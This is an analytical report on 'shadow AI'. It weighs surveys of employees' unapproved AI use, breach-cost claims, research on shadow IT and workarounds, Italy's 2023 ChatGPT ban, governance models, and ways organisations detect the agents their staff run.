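In the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The workplace results come from the roughly 32,000 respondents who had jobs (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). KPMG, a professional services firm, paid for part of the study, but a university team ran it independently.

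The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had done various things at work. Of these employees, 44 per cent said they had used AI in ways that went against policies or guidelines, and 61 per cent said they had avoided revealing that they had used it. Both figures count people who answered "rarely", and fall to 31 and 42 per cent without those answers.

Neither figure measures the use of unapproved tools. An employee can break a policy by entering customer records into an approved tool, and can hide their use of a tool the employer supplied.

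1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) comes closer, reporting that 27 per cent of employees had used AI applications that their company had not bought or approved. This figure probably covers only respondents outside IT and security, although people usually quote it with the full sample of 5,200 desk workers in six countries. That sample included 1,901 IT and security workers, and 1Password reports a related question about AI for a base of 3,292 "employees".

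In a survey commissioned by BlackFog (2026), which sells software to stop data leaving a company, a much higher share of employees, 49 per cent, used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. The survey, conducted in November 2025, covered 2,000 employees, half in Britain and half in the United States, all at companies with more than 500 staff.

Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that a survey by the news site Cybernews found 59 per cent of respondents use unapproved AI tools at work. According to MarketingProfs, the survey covered 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025.

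Lenovo's press release *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* reports that more than 70 per cent of employees use AI weekly, with up to a third operating beyond the IT department's oversight. The headline's 70 per cent therefore seems to be the figure for weekly use, mislabelled as uncontrolled use. It is unclear whether the third refers to all employees or only to weekly users, in which case it would be about 23 per cent of employees.

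Lenovo's lower figure may come from questions about what employers fail to provide, rather than from a question about unapproved tools. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives the range as one-fifth to one-third of workers. It also reports that 22 per cent of AI users had an employer that provided no AI tools, and 31 per cent had one that provided no training. Those percentages are so close to the ends of the range that Lenovo may have derived it from them.

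| Survey | When | Who answered | Sponsor | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Ever used AI against policies or guidelines | 44% |
| 1Password | Published 2025 | Desk workers, six countries | Seller of access-management software | Used AI applications the company had not bought or approved | 27% |
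| Cybernews | Aug 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | News site | Use AI tools the employer has not approved | 59% |
| BlackFog | Nov 2025 | 2,000 UK and US staff at firms of over 500 | Seller of data-protection software | Use AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Lenovo | Dec 2025 and Jan 2026 | 6,000 staff at firms of 1,000 or more, 12 countries | Seller of computers and device management | Use AI beyond IT's oversight | Up to a third |

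### How the definition changes the answer

An unapproved tool can be one the employer has forbidden, one that isn't on an approved list, or merely one the employer didn't supply. Each definition gives a different count, even within one survey. Gillespie and colleagues report that 27 per cent of employees never use AI at work, so their results for AI users convert to shares of all employees as follows.

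| What the employee does | Share of AI users | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Uses free public AI tools for work | 70% | 51% |
| Uses no AI tool that the employer provides | 58% | 42% |
| Has ever used AI against policies or guidelines | 44% | 32% |
| Does so at least sometimes | 31% | 23% |

A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures as the extent of AI use outside the employer's control. The top row includes people who use a free chatbot with their manager's approval, while the bottom row leaves out someone who pasted a confidential contract into an AI tool only once.

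People often mistake surveys of AI tools that employers did not supply for surveys of tools that employers forbade. IDC's *Shadow AI* (2025) found that 39 per cent of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work, 17 per cent used tools they paid for themselves and 23 per cent used tools from their organisation. IDC presents these figures as the scale of unauthorised use, but an employee breaks no rule by using a free tool if the company supplies none and does not object. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75 per cent of knowledge workers used generative AI and 78 per cent of those users brought their own tools. That is about 58 per cent of all knowledge workers, but this figure also does not show how many employers objected.

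Respondents also have to know the policy before they can report breaking it. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 19 per cent of employees didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and 56 per cent of AI users had used a tool without knowing if it was allowed. Among employees whose organisation had no policy, 33 per cent still reported behaviour that the researchers count as breaking policy, such as uploading company information to public tools.

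1Password's results show the same confusion. Only 6 per cent of IT and security staff believed their company had no AI policy, compared with 16 per cent of other employees. Another 11 per cent of other employees didn't know what the policy was. Some of these people would guess if asked about approved tools.

People may also use an unapproved version of an approved product. BlackFog found that 34 per cent of respondents used free versions of AI tools that their company had approved. Someone doing this might reasonably deny using unsanctioned tools, but the company's log and contract for the licensed version may not cover that work.

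### Why similar samples still disagree

Country differences can't explain much of the range. 1Password's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives 28 per cent for Britain and 25 per cent for the United States, while BlackFog found 49 per cent in a sample from the same two countries. Cybernews found more than twice 1Password's American figure. Chance can't explain these gaps either, since a random sample of 1,000 people would usually land within about three percentage points of the true share.

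Company size could explain some of the difference. BlackFog surveyed only firms with more than 500 staff. Large firms are more likely to keep a formal list of approved software, and any tool not on that list counts as unsanctioned. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, a page that tracks these statistics, notes that the share rises both when staff adopt a new tool and when the employer has not yet classified one already in use.

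Other surveys exclude people who don't use AI. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* draws on 1,000 American office workers, all of whom were familiar with AI tools. The 492 knowledge workers in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) had all worked with AI in the previous three months. If half the people in such a sample used unapproved tools, and 70 per cent of the workforce used AI, then 35 per cent of all employees would be using unapproved tools.

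Survey sponsors that sell controls on AI use have an interest in high figures. The highest figure here comes from UpGuard, a security company. It found that 80 per cent of employees and 68 per cent of security leaders used unapproved AI tools, according to TechIntelPro's *UpGuard Report* (2025). A sponsor can influence the result through its choice of question, sample and headline, as Lenovo's release shows. But commercial interest doesn't predict the figures very well, since 1Password, which also sells controls, found the lowest share.

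Surveys can also underestimate unapproved AI use. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may under-report behaviour they think looks bad, even in an anonymous survey. 1Password thinks its figure of 52 per cent for employees who download apps without permission is too low, because many people don't think of a tool in a browser tab as an app. The same mistake could lead people to report less AI use than they should.

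### When managers know about it

Much unapproved use happens with a manager's support. In the Cybernews survey, 57 per cent of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about and supported it. *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces* reports that another 16 per cent had managers who didn't care.

These answers split the 59 per cent who used unapproved tools into three groups. About 34 per cent of all respondents used them with their manager's support, about 9 per cent had an indifferent manager, and roughly 16 per cent had a manager who disapproved or didn't know.

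Few of the people in the survey were defying a ban. Only 10 per cent of all respondents said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI. Even if all of them used it anyway, at least 83 per cent of the people using unapproved tools would know of no strict ban at their company. Another 16 per cent of respondents worked for companies that actively encouraged such tools, where "unapproved" probably means only that the tools had not been formally approved.

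Executives and senior managers were more likely than other staff to use unapproved tools, and 93 per cent of them did so. Some presumably had the authority to approve those tools.

A manager's support doesn't restore oversight, because the security team still has no log and the manager may not know where the data goes. But these employees are more like the convenience users described earlier than determined evaders, and a company that treated all 59 per cent as rule-breakers would misjudge most of them.

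Together, the surveys make it likely that between a quarter and a half of office workers at larger companies have used an AI tool that nobody formally approved. The share who knowingly break an explicit ban is probably much smaller. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of employees reported a ban on generative AI at their organisation, although bans may have become more common since their fieldwork.

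### What records from company devices show

Records of what people do avoid the problems of memory and embarrassment that affect self-reports. The most widely quoted recent records come from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by Verizon, the American telecoms company. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the 2026 edition, which classes 45 per cent of employees as "regular users of AI (authorized or not)" on their company devices.

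Regular AI use on company devices tripled from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. The rise includes employees who used the tool their employer had bought for them, so it does not show what share of use was unapproved.

Some accounts confuse using AI at work with using it without approval. Current Analysis' *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the share of employees "using shadow AI" rose from 15 to 45 per cent. Those figures count regular AI users, so the claim could be true only if none of them had an approved tool. The tracking page whose headline now gives BlackFog's 49 per cent previously made the same error. According to its correction, the page had combined data on adoption with a claim about approval that no source had made.

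The mistake is easy to make because Verizon discusses shadow AI alongside the adoption figure. Security Point Break's *Verizon 2026 DBIR Biggest Security Shifts* (2026) correctly describes the rise as one in generative AI use, but under a heading about the expansion of shadow AI, so a hurried reader could combine the two. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* avoids the problem by referring to "frequent use of AI tools".

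Verizon found that shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action detected in data-loss records, with a share four times that of the previous year. These figures can't be converted into a percentage of employees who use shadow AI. The share could have risen because more people leaked data to AI tools, because companies got better at detecting it, or because other kinds of accident became rarer.

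Verizon also reports that 67 per cent of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on their company devices. If that share applies to the regular users, about 30 per cent of all employees regularly used AI at work through such an account. This is close to the lower survey figures, but using a non-corporate account isn't the same as using AI without approval. A small firm may tell its staff to use their own accounts, and an employee may use a company account for a purpose the company forbids.

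In Verizon's records, people submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other type of data, so developers were probably well represented. The published figures don't separate code that people pasted into a chatbot from code that an agent read and sent on its own.

Two other figures cited on the tracking page don't support its suggestion to plan on roughly half of employees using unapproved AI tools. In records from Harmonic Security, close to three-quarters of companies' ChatGPT use went through personal accounts. That figure covers use of one product, which a few heavy users could dominate. In a Gartner survey, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had confirmed that staff used prohibited AI tools, but an organisation would count towards that figure if it suspected a single employee.

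Records from company devices also miss work done on other machines. 1Password surveyed people who had worked on devices their employer didn't provide. On those devices, 57 per cent of IT and security staff and 34 per cent of other knowledge workers had used AI applications. Nearly half of the IT and security staff, the group most likely to run agents, had developed software on them.

### What unapproved AI adds to the cost of a breach

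Surveys of unapproved AI, or "shadow AI", often estimate what it costs. The 2025 edition of IBM's annual data breach study, based on research by the Ponemon Institute, covered 600 breached organisations. One in five reported a breach due to shadow AI. According to TechInformed, average breach costs were $670,000 higher at organisations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with low levels or none.

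IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) describes the same result more strongly, stating that a high level of shadow AI "added" $670,000. The comparison doesn't establish that shadow AI caused the difference. A company where staff use many unapproved tools may also have an overstretched security team, poor records of where its data is, or a large workforce spread over many offices. Any of these could make a breach more expensive, even if no AI tool was involved.

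IBM's $670,000 figure comes from comparing breach costs at organisations with different levels of shadow AI. An expensive breach at a company with a high level would count towards the figure even if it began with a stolen password. *Journal of Accountancy* changes the meaning further by describing the $670,000 as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI compared with one caused by approved AI.

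IBM's 2026 report on data breaches covers 602 organisations that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year to 43 per cent, and these breaches also became more expensive. More than two-thirds of the organisations had no governance process to limit shadow AI.

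This large increase fits with the rapid spread of AI at work. But an incident can involve an unapproved tool without having started with it. As more employees use AI, investigators will find unapproved use at more of the companies they examine, whatever caused the breach.

The most prominent number in the new edition concerns attackers' use of AI, not employees choosing their own tools. IBM (2026) found that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's average.

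Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) also claims more than the data support when it names the spread of shadow AI as one cause of record breach costs. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare companies of similar size and security spending, or follow the same companies as their use of unapproved tools changed. They would also need data on companies that had no breach to learn whether unapproved AI makes a breach more likely, because IBM's sample includes only companies that had one.

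IBM's definition of shadow AI also limits how well its figures measure the use of agents. In the 2025 edition, shadow AI means workers downloading or using unapproved internet-based AI tools. That might not include an agent running on a local model, or an approved coding agent that a developer has connected to another model address.

### The missing count for agents

Canale and Soulis divide shadow AI into a first wave, in which employees pasted text into a chatbot in a browser, and a second, in which they run agents that act on the computer with the employees' privileges. The surveys above cover almost only the first wave. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, agents did not appear as a category, while 73 per cent of AI users named general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT among their main ones and 45 per cent named voice assistants such as Siri.

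One result from BlackFog's survey comes closer to measuring the use of unapproved agents. It found that 51 per cent of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight. This is slightly more than the 49 per cent who used unsanctioned tools, so if both figures describe the full sample, at least a few people had made unapproved connections to approved tools. Such a connection can give an AI tool the access to email or files that an agent needs. But the figure would also include a transcription service that reads a calendar, and BlackFog didn't report how many of the connected tools could take actions.

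Snyk scanned developers' machines and found that 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one MCP server installed, and that some of these servers were not in their company's central inventory (cited by Canale and Soulis). This is better evidence about agents, but it doesn't show whether anybody used the servers or whether the agents' requests went through a gateway.

Interviews give little evidence of how many people do this. In interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 26 of 27 Australian infrastructure operators said unapproved AI use was common, and one interviewee put it at 80 or 90 per cent of people. These were managers' impressions, and they concerned chatbots rather than agents. An older review of 107 studies, cited by Canale and Soulis, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT, which gives some reason to doubt managers' estimates.

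None of these results is enough to calculate the share of agent use that bypasses a monitored route. A researcher would have to find employees who run agents, confirm that their employers had a monitored route, and count the sessions that bypassed it. A survey about unapproved tools misses developers who keep the approved harness and change only the model address, because they can honestly say the tool is approved. It also wrongly includes the many people whose employers have no monitored route.

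Surveys also count people, but a control's coverage depends on how much each person uses AI. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 490 each send two requests a month to an unapproved chatbot, or 980 in total. Another 20, all developers, run agents outside the gateway for five sessions a week, with 100 tool calls per session. Over four weeks, those agents make 40,000 tool calls. If the developers returned to the gateway, the share of staff using AI outside approved routes would fall only from 51 to 49 per cent, but nearly all the unmonitored activity would disappear.

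The numbers in that example are invented, and the real proportion could be much lower. Fewer employees run agents than use chatbots, and a developer whose approved agent works well may have little reason to switch. But many developers already have a second coding agent installed.

A better survey could ask developers which harnesses, accounts and model addresses they used in the past week, and compare the answers with what their employer permits. Even that would miss people who don't know they are bypassing the approved route, such as a developer whose new laptop was never configured with the gateway's address. A company could learn more by comparing the agent sessions recorded on its machines with those in its gateway's log, and it could publish the difference.

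## Why do people go around approved tools, and do bans help?

Most people who go around approved tools want to finish their work faster or do it better. Researchers reported this long before generative AI, and managers now give much the same reasons for unapproved AI use. There is far less evidence on whether bans help, and the most detailed study of a ban covers a country rather than a workplace.

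### What research on shadow IT found

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 academic works published between 2000 and 2018. The most common explanations for shadow IT were that official systems fell short and that the IT department was out of step with the rest of the business. Each appeared in 41 per cent of the works. Only 12 per cent mentioned a lack of restrictions.

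These percentages show how often researchers discussed a cause, not how many employees it affected. More than half of the works relied on interviews, which are good for finding reasons but can't show which one matters most. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, which also covers 107 works, found that 55 of them used no established theory to explain their findings.

In one study that Klotz and colleagues describe, people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as non-users did. The researchers concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using shadow systems. Colleagues' behaviour also influenced whether people used shadow IT, and those who used it tended to be more focused on results than their co-workers.

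Another study in the review suggests why so many managers tolerate unapproved tools. All ten IT managers interviewed mentioned security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

### What became of shadow systems once companies found them

Employers often decide that an unapproved system is worth keeping. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) traced 27 shadow systems through 35 interviews with people who had built, used or managed them. The systems came from 17 organisations based in Germany or Switzerland.

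| What happened to the system | Number |
|---|---|
| The company replaced it | 11 |
| The business unit kept running it, now openly | 8 |
| The IT department took it over | 4 |
| The company dropped it without a replacement | 4 |

One of the dropped systems was an on-board computer that a recycling firm's subsidiary had bought to route its trucks. The hardware soon became outdated and the software supplier went bankrupt. A bank, by contrast, kept a system that delivered market data to its trading and other units, because it worked well and many people relied on it. The bank's IT department took it over.

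In the three takeovers that fitted the study's main pattern, the company had strict IT policies and little trust between the IT department and the business. Those policies had not prevented the systems from appearing, unless they were introduced later. Trust seems to have made replacement easier in some cases. At an IT services firm, an employee had built a planning database that produced unreliable data. The firm involved the employee in building the new system instead of blaming them, and so kept their knowledge.

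The interviewers asked for cases that people considered critical or revealing, so the table can't show how often companies in general keep shadow systems. But it shows that companies have options besides tolerating a tool or banning it. These options are harder to apply to an employee's private chatbot account, which a company can't take over as it could a database.

### The effort of following the rules

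Security researchers have explained the same behaviour by the effort that rules demand. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They proposed that each employee has a limited willingness to take trouble for the employer's benefit. Every rule that takes time or gets in the way of a task uses up some of that willingness, and once it runs out, the employee starts to ignore rules.

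If this is right, each rule employees have to follow leaves them less willing to follow the others, including a rule against AI. Developers who have to approve hundreds of harmless agent actions may be less willing to put up with a gateway that slows them down. The budget is a metaphor, though, and 17 interviews aren't enough to show how large it is or how quickly it runs out.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines how nurses bypassed a control they had strong reasons to respect. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software checks that they match. The researchers observed nurses, interviewed staff and examined records across five hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround, such as fixing a patient's barcode to a cart or doorframe so that nurses could scan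 it without going to the bed. The workarounds had 31 types of cause, including damaged labels, flat batteries, weak wireless signals and emergencies. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10 per cent of the medications they charted.

The hospital cases matter for agents because a workaround can leave a normal-looking record. Scanning a barcode on a doorframe produces the same kind of record as a proper bedside check, and a gateway log can look complete while other requests bypass the gateway. Many of the workarounds were caused by equipment faults, such as flat batteries, that more discipline would not have fixed.

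People who break a rule may still care about its purpose. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. Some who thought they couldn't follow the official policy had made their own security arrangements, usually without the security team's knowledge. Similarly, a developer might remove customers' names from a file before giving it to an unapproved chatbot. This is safer than sending the original, but the company can't check whether the developer removed every name.

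### Do the same reasons apply to AI?

The older explanations also apply well to chatbots. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 people at Australian infrastructure operators between December 2025 and April 2026, who described causes very similar to most of those in the earlier review.

| Cause of shadow IT | Share of the 107 works | What the Australian interviewees said about AI |
|---|---|---|
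| Official systems fall short | 41% | Approved tools couldn't handle the data people had, and some databases dated from the 1980s |
| IT and the business are out of step | 41% | Staff were unsure which uses of approved tools the company allowed |
| Employees' motivation and colleagues' example | 30% | AI saved time on drafting, and staff took executives' enthusiasm as permission |
| Technology is easy to get | 21% | People already had AI on their phones, tablets and computers |
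| The IT department is slow | 21% | Planning cycles of four or five years delayed approved tools |
| The alternative seems cheaper | 19% | Public tools cost staff little or nothing, while company licences needed a budget |

The interviewees were mostly senior staff describing other people's motives. They may have wanted to see their colleagues as well-meaning, and employees may not tell a manager that they dislike being watched. Some people also hide AI use for reasons unrelated to policy. In the 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study that Canale and Soulis cite, 52 per cent of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. They might fear looking replaceable even when their employer has paid for the tool.

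Unlike older shadow IT, AI can arrive without any decision by the employee. Several Australian interviewees complained that suppliers had switched on AI features in products the company already used. Staff then tried the features before anyone had assessed them. An employee who does this may be using approved software in a way the company hasn't approved.

None of the interviewees had seen any unapproved agents, so it is unclear how well these reasons explain why people use such agents. People probably change a model address for reasons such as cost or an outage, which fit the older findings. But changing the address takes much less effort than building a shadow database did in 2010, so a smaller annoyance may prompt it.

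### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, starting at the end of March 2023, over privacy concerns. The block let researchers compare people who had suddenly lost an AI tool with similar people who had not.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain from Monday to Thursday before Italy's ban and from Monday to Thursday after it. They then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all four countries equally.

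The ban had no significant effect on the overall amount of code that Italian developers produced. The results varied with experience, which the researchers judged by the age of a user's GitHub account:

| Group | Main result after the ban |
|---|---|
| All users | No significant change in output, but they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and tasks) |
| Less experienced users | Chance of recording output on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23 per cent |
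| More experienced users | No significant change in output, but weak evidence that they closed fewer issues |

Project owners also accepted more of the less experienced users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users code with errors they couldn't easily spot, though they also consider that it may simply have distracted the users. Coding models have improved so much since 2023 that this result is weak evidence of how a ban would affect output now.

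An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), gave a much more dramatic figure, a drop of about 50 per cent in developers' output for two business days after the ban. That figure covered only software releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to install. On an average day, 2.4 per cent of users with a listed employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not fall, and users without a listed organisation showed no effect. The 2024 version replaced this paper, so the 50 per cent figure is no longer good evidence of how much a ban reduces output.

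Investors seem to have expected the ban to be expensive. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study in which shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7 per cent worse than comparable European shares during the ban. WashU, the American university where some of the researchers work, says the ban harmed firms' productivity. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and the GitHub records show no overall fall in output.

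### How Italians responded to the ban

Many people in Italy looked for a way around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a weighted combination of other European countries to estimate how much people in Italy would have searched Google for virtual private networks without the ban. These networks can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, searches were 52 points above the estimate on a 100-point index, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the week.

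People who search for a tool don't necessarily use it, and the researchers had no daily data on the use of these networks. They did have data on Tor, a system that hides where a user is connecting from. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, was about 9 per cent higher over the week. These figures cover everyone in Italy and don't show who then used ChatGPT.

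The same study also contains indirect evidence that the ban interrupted some users for a few days, even though anyone could bypass it with a free guide. Less experienced developers' work changed after the ban, which probably wouldn't have happened if every user had got around it at once. The change peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, which may mean that people gradually returned to ChatGPT.

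The Italian case is a poor guide to workplace bans for several reasons. Italian developers who looked for a workaround were not disobeying an employer, so they did not risk their jobs. Many companies forbid these workarounds on their own devices and networks, which could make a workplace ban harder to escape. But an employee can evade a workplace ban by switching to a phone, while the national ban applied to phones too. The study also covered only a few days and only public projects, and it did not count how many people stopped using ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot remained available throughout, so developers still had access to an AI tool.

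### A model in which bans fail by assumption

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, study employees who use personal AI accounts for work. They report that banning this use barely changes the risk, but their result comes from a model, not from observing companies that introduced bans.

The model has five levels of governance, with prohibition at the bottom. Each level has some of seven families of technical control, such as software that stops confidential data from leaving or gateways that block websites. One of the model's measures is a gap index, which estimates how much of the protection in standard AI governance frameworks an organisation can't enforce on personal accounts. If *k* is the number of control families in use, the index is:

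0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *k*/7)

| Level | Control families in use | Gap index |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | 1 | 0.67 |
| Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | 6 | 0.18 |
| Optimised | 7 | 0.08 |

Prohibition scores worst because the model defines it as a written ban with no technical controls. The formula has no term for how employees respond, so the score would still be 0.77 even if the ban persuaded nine in ten of them to stop. Bello and Hastings tested other values for some of their assumptions and the order of the levels never changed, but they acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees this.

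The index also weights every control family equally. A company that banned AI and blocked the main AI websites would score 0.67 for using one family, the same as a company that only scanned its systems for sensitive data. The two companies would probably have very different amounts of unapproved use.

Canale and Soulis cite the model to argue that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. They may well be right, but the model can't support that conclusion because it assumes what it would need to show. Bello and Hastings plan to replace some of the assumed numbers with measurements from a laboratory where scripted employees use AI. This could show how well the technical controls work, but not how real employees react to a ban.

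### Do approved tools and training work better?

Supplying an approved tool is a popular alternative to a ban, and many of the Australian organisations had supplied one, most often Microsoft Copilot. Interviewees thought this reduced the use of public tools, but some staff kept using them, particularly where they found the approved tool less capable or harder to get. One interviewee said that people had been using ChatGPT before the company had a policy and that "the inertia of that has continued".

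This is a reason to supply the approved tool early, but it is only testimony. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure unapproved use before and after the new tools arrived. Much of an approved tool's use may also come from staff who would never have opened ChatGPT, so a company can't assume that every Copilot user has switched from an unapproved tool. There is also weak evidence from Italy that having another tool may not stop people from looking for workarounds. Searches for ways around the ban jumped there even though developers still had GitHub Copilot, but the searches came from the general public too.

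The evidence on training is just as thin, and whether training helps depends on why people break the rules. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80 per cent of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. Telling these people the rule might be enough. But Bello and Hastings cite survey evidence that most people use unapproved AI tools despite knowing the policy, and reminding them of it would help little. According to another study in the older review, greater awareness of the risks might not reduce shadow IT at all.

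Training in the Australian organisations often covered sensitive data but rarely mentioned unapproved AI, so an employee could finish it without learning which tools to avoid. Some organisations also showed warnings on screen or followed up with a conversation. At one organisation, staff who said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude learned that they could turn on some of the same models inside Copilot. This seems a sensible response to someone who wants a better model, but the interviews give no figures for how many people changed their habits.

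An employer could test these measures fairly cheaply. It could give an approved agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams, give it to the rest three months later, and compare the two groups' use of unapproved tools during those three months. It could test training the same way. It would need an anonymous survey as well as records from company devices, because those records miss work on personal machines.

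### When a ban may still be worth having

Many employees don't know whether they may use a particular AI tool, and a clear written ban removes the doubt. It also gives the company a fair basis for discipline, since it would be hard to punish people for using a tool that nobody had told them to avoid. A manager uneasy about a team's habits can point to the rule instead of winning an argument about risk.

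A ban may also stop casual users, who are probably the largest group. Someone who uses a chatbot because it is the nearest tool may not bother if it is blocked and another tool is available. The only Australian organisation to report no unapproved AI use credited early and thorough blocking. Its security team might not see what staff do on their phones, so some use may have gone unnoticed, but blocking could still have prevented the habit from forming.

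Many of the other interviewees feared that a ban would move AI use to personal devices, where they could neither see it nor talk to staff about it. How much this matters depends on how many people move and how many stop. Suppose 100 employees use an unapproved chatbot on company laptops and the company can see all of them. After a ban, 60 stop, 30 switch to their phones and 10 carry on. The number of users falls by 60 per cent, but the company's records show a fall of 90 per cent because they miss the 30 people on phones, who make up three-quarters of the remaining users.

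These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company shouldn't judge a ban by the company's own logs. A ban can still succeed even if it pushes some use out of sight. The company may be worse off if the 30 people who moved handle the most sensitive work, but it has probably gained if they mostly use their phones for help with wording.

Narrow bans are easier to defend than general ones. All the Australian organisations had blocked the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, following government advice, and their staff had plenty of other tools. Some kinds of data also justify a strict rule because the harm happens as soon as someone enters them. Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 ruling in which an American court found that legal privilege did not protect case strategy that a defendant had typed into a consumer AI assistant. Klotz and colleagues think a complete ban is usually unreasonable,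 but they accept strict bans for critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

The timing of a ban also matters. Several Australian organisations blocked public tools only after supplying an alternative, so their staff did not have to choose between obeying the rule and finishing the job. A company that bans public tools before buying a replacement gives its staff months to get used to getting around the ban.

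A ban on agents may also push less work onto personal devices than a ban on chatbots would. An employee can retype a question for a chatbot on a phone or photograph the screen, but a coding agent needs the files themselves. To use one on a personal computer, the employee would have to copy the company's code there, which takes more effort and is harder to excuse as a mistake.

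## Can an organisation see which agents its people run?

An organisation can find most well-known agents on the computers it manages. It will miss many home-made agents, and it has little chance of finding agents on personal machines. Many organisations probably see less than they could. Canale and Soulis cite a rough estimate by Snyk, based on customers of its discovery product, that security teams see about a third of the AI in their organisations.

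Which agents an organisation can find depends on where it collects evidence. Canale and Soulis rate the main methods as follows, based on how each works rather than on measured results.

| Source of evidence | Known products | Home-made agents | Local models | Laptops away from the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Analysis of encrypted traffic | Partly | Partly | No | No |
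| Software inventory | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Continuous device records | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Vendors' agent discovery | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

### What network logs show

Checking network logs for AI use is now a routine administrative task. The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) describes how administrators open a dashboard of network traffic, filter it for AI applications and MCP servers, and identify the people using them.

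Dashboards like this match traffic against a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, but its discovery tool can't find applications missing from it. A basic network log shows only that a laptop contacted a model provider, so an approved assistant and a private script look the same if they use the same provider.

Software on the laptop can fill some of these gaps. Microsoft offers a network service that links an agent's traffic to the user, device and program behind it, and can do so even when the laptop is outside the office. Microsoft says this requires no new deployment, but that applies only to customers who already run its client on each device and let the service decrypt traffic for inspection.

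The service labels an agent "managed" if the organisation has registered it with Microsoft's identity system and "shadow" if it hasn't, so an approved agent that nobody registered would count as shadow AI. Microsoft lists Ollama, a program for running local models, as an example of what the service can find. The service could presumably detect Ollama only when it makes an outside connection, for instance to download a model.

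### Recognising agents from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a message's contents but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise 50 agents from these patterns. It reached an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed agents and no false identifications. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents that were not in the training data.

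In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of ten models had produced an answer. They also trained a classifier to recognise what kind of task a team of agents was doing. Its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data. Guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time.

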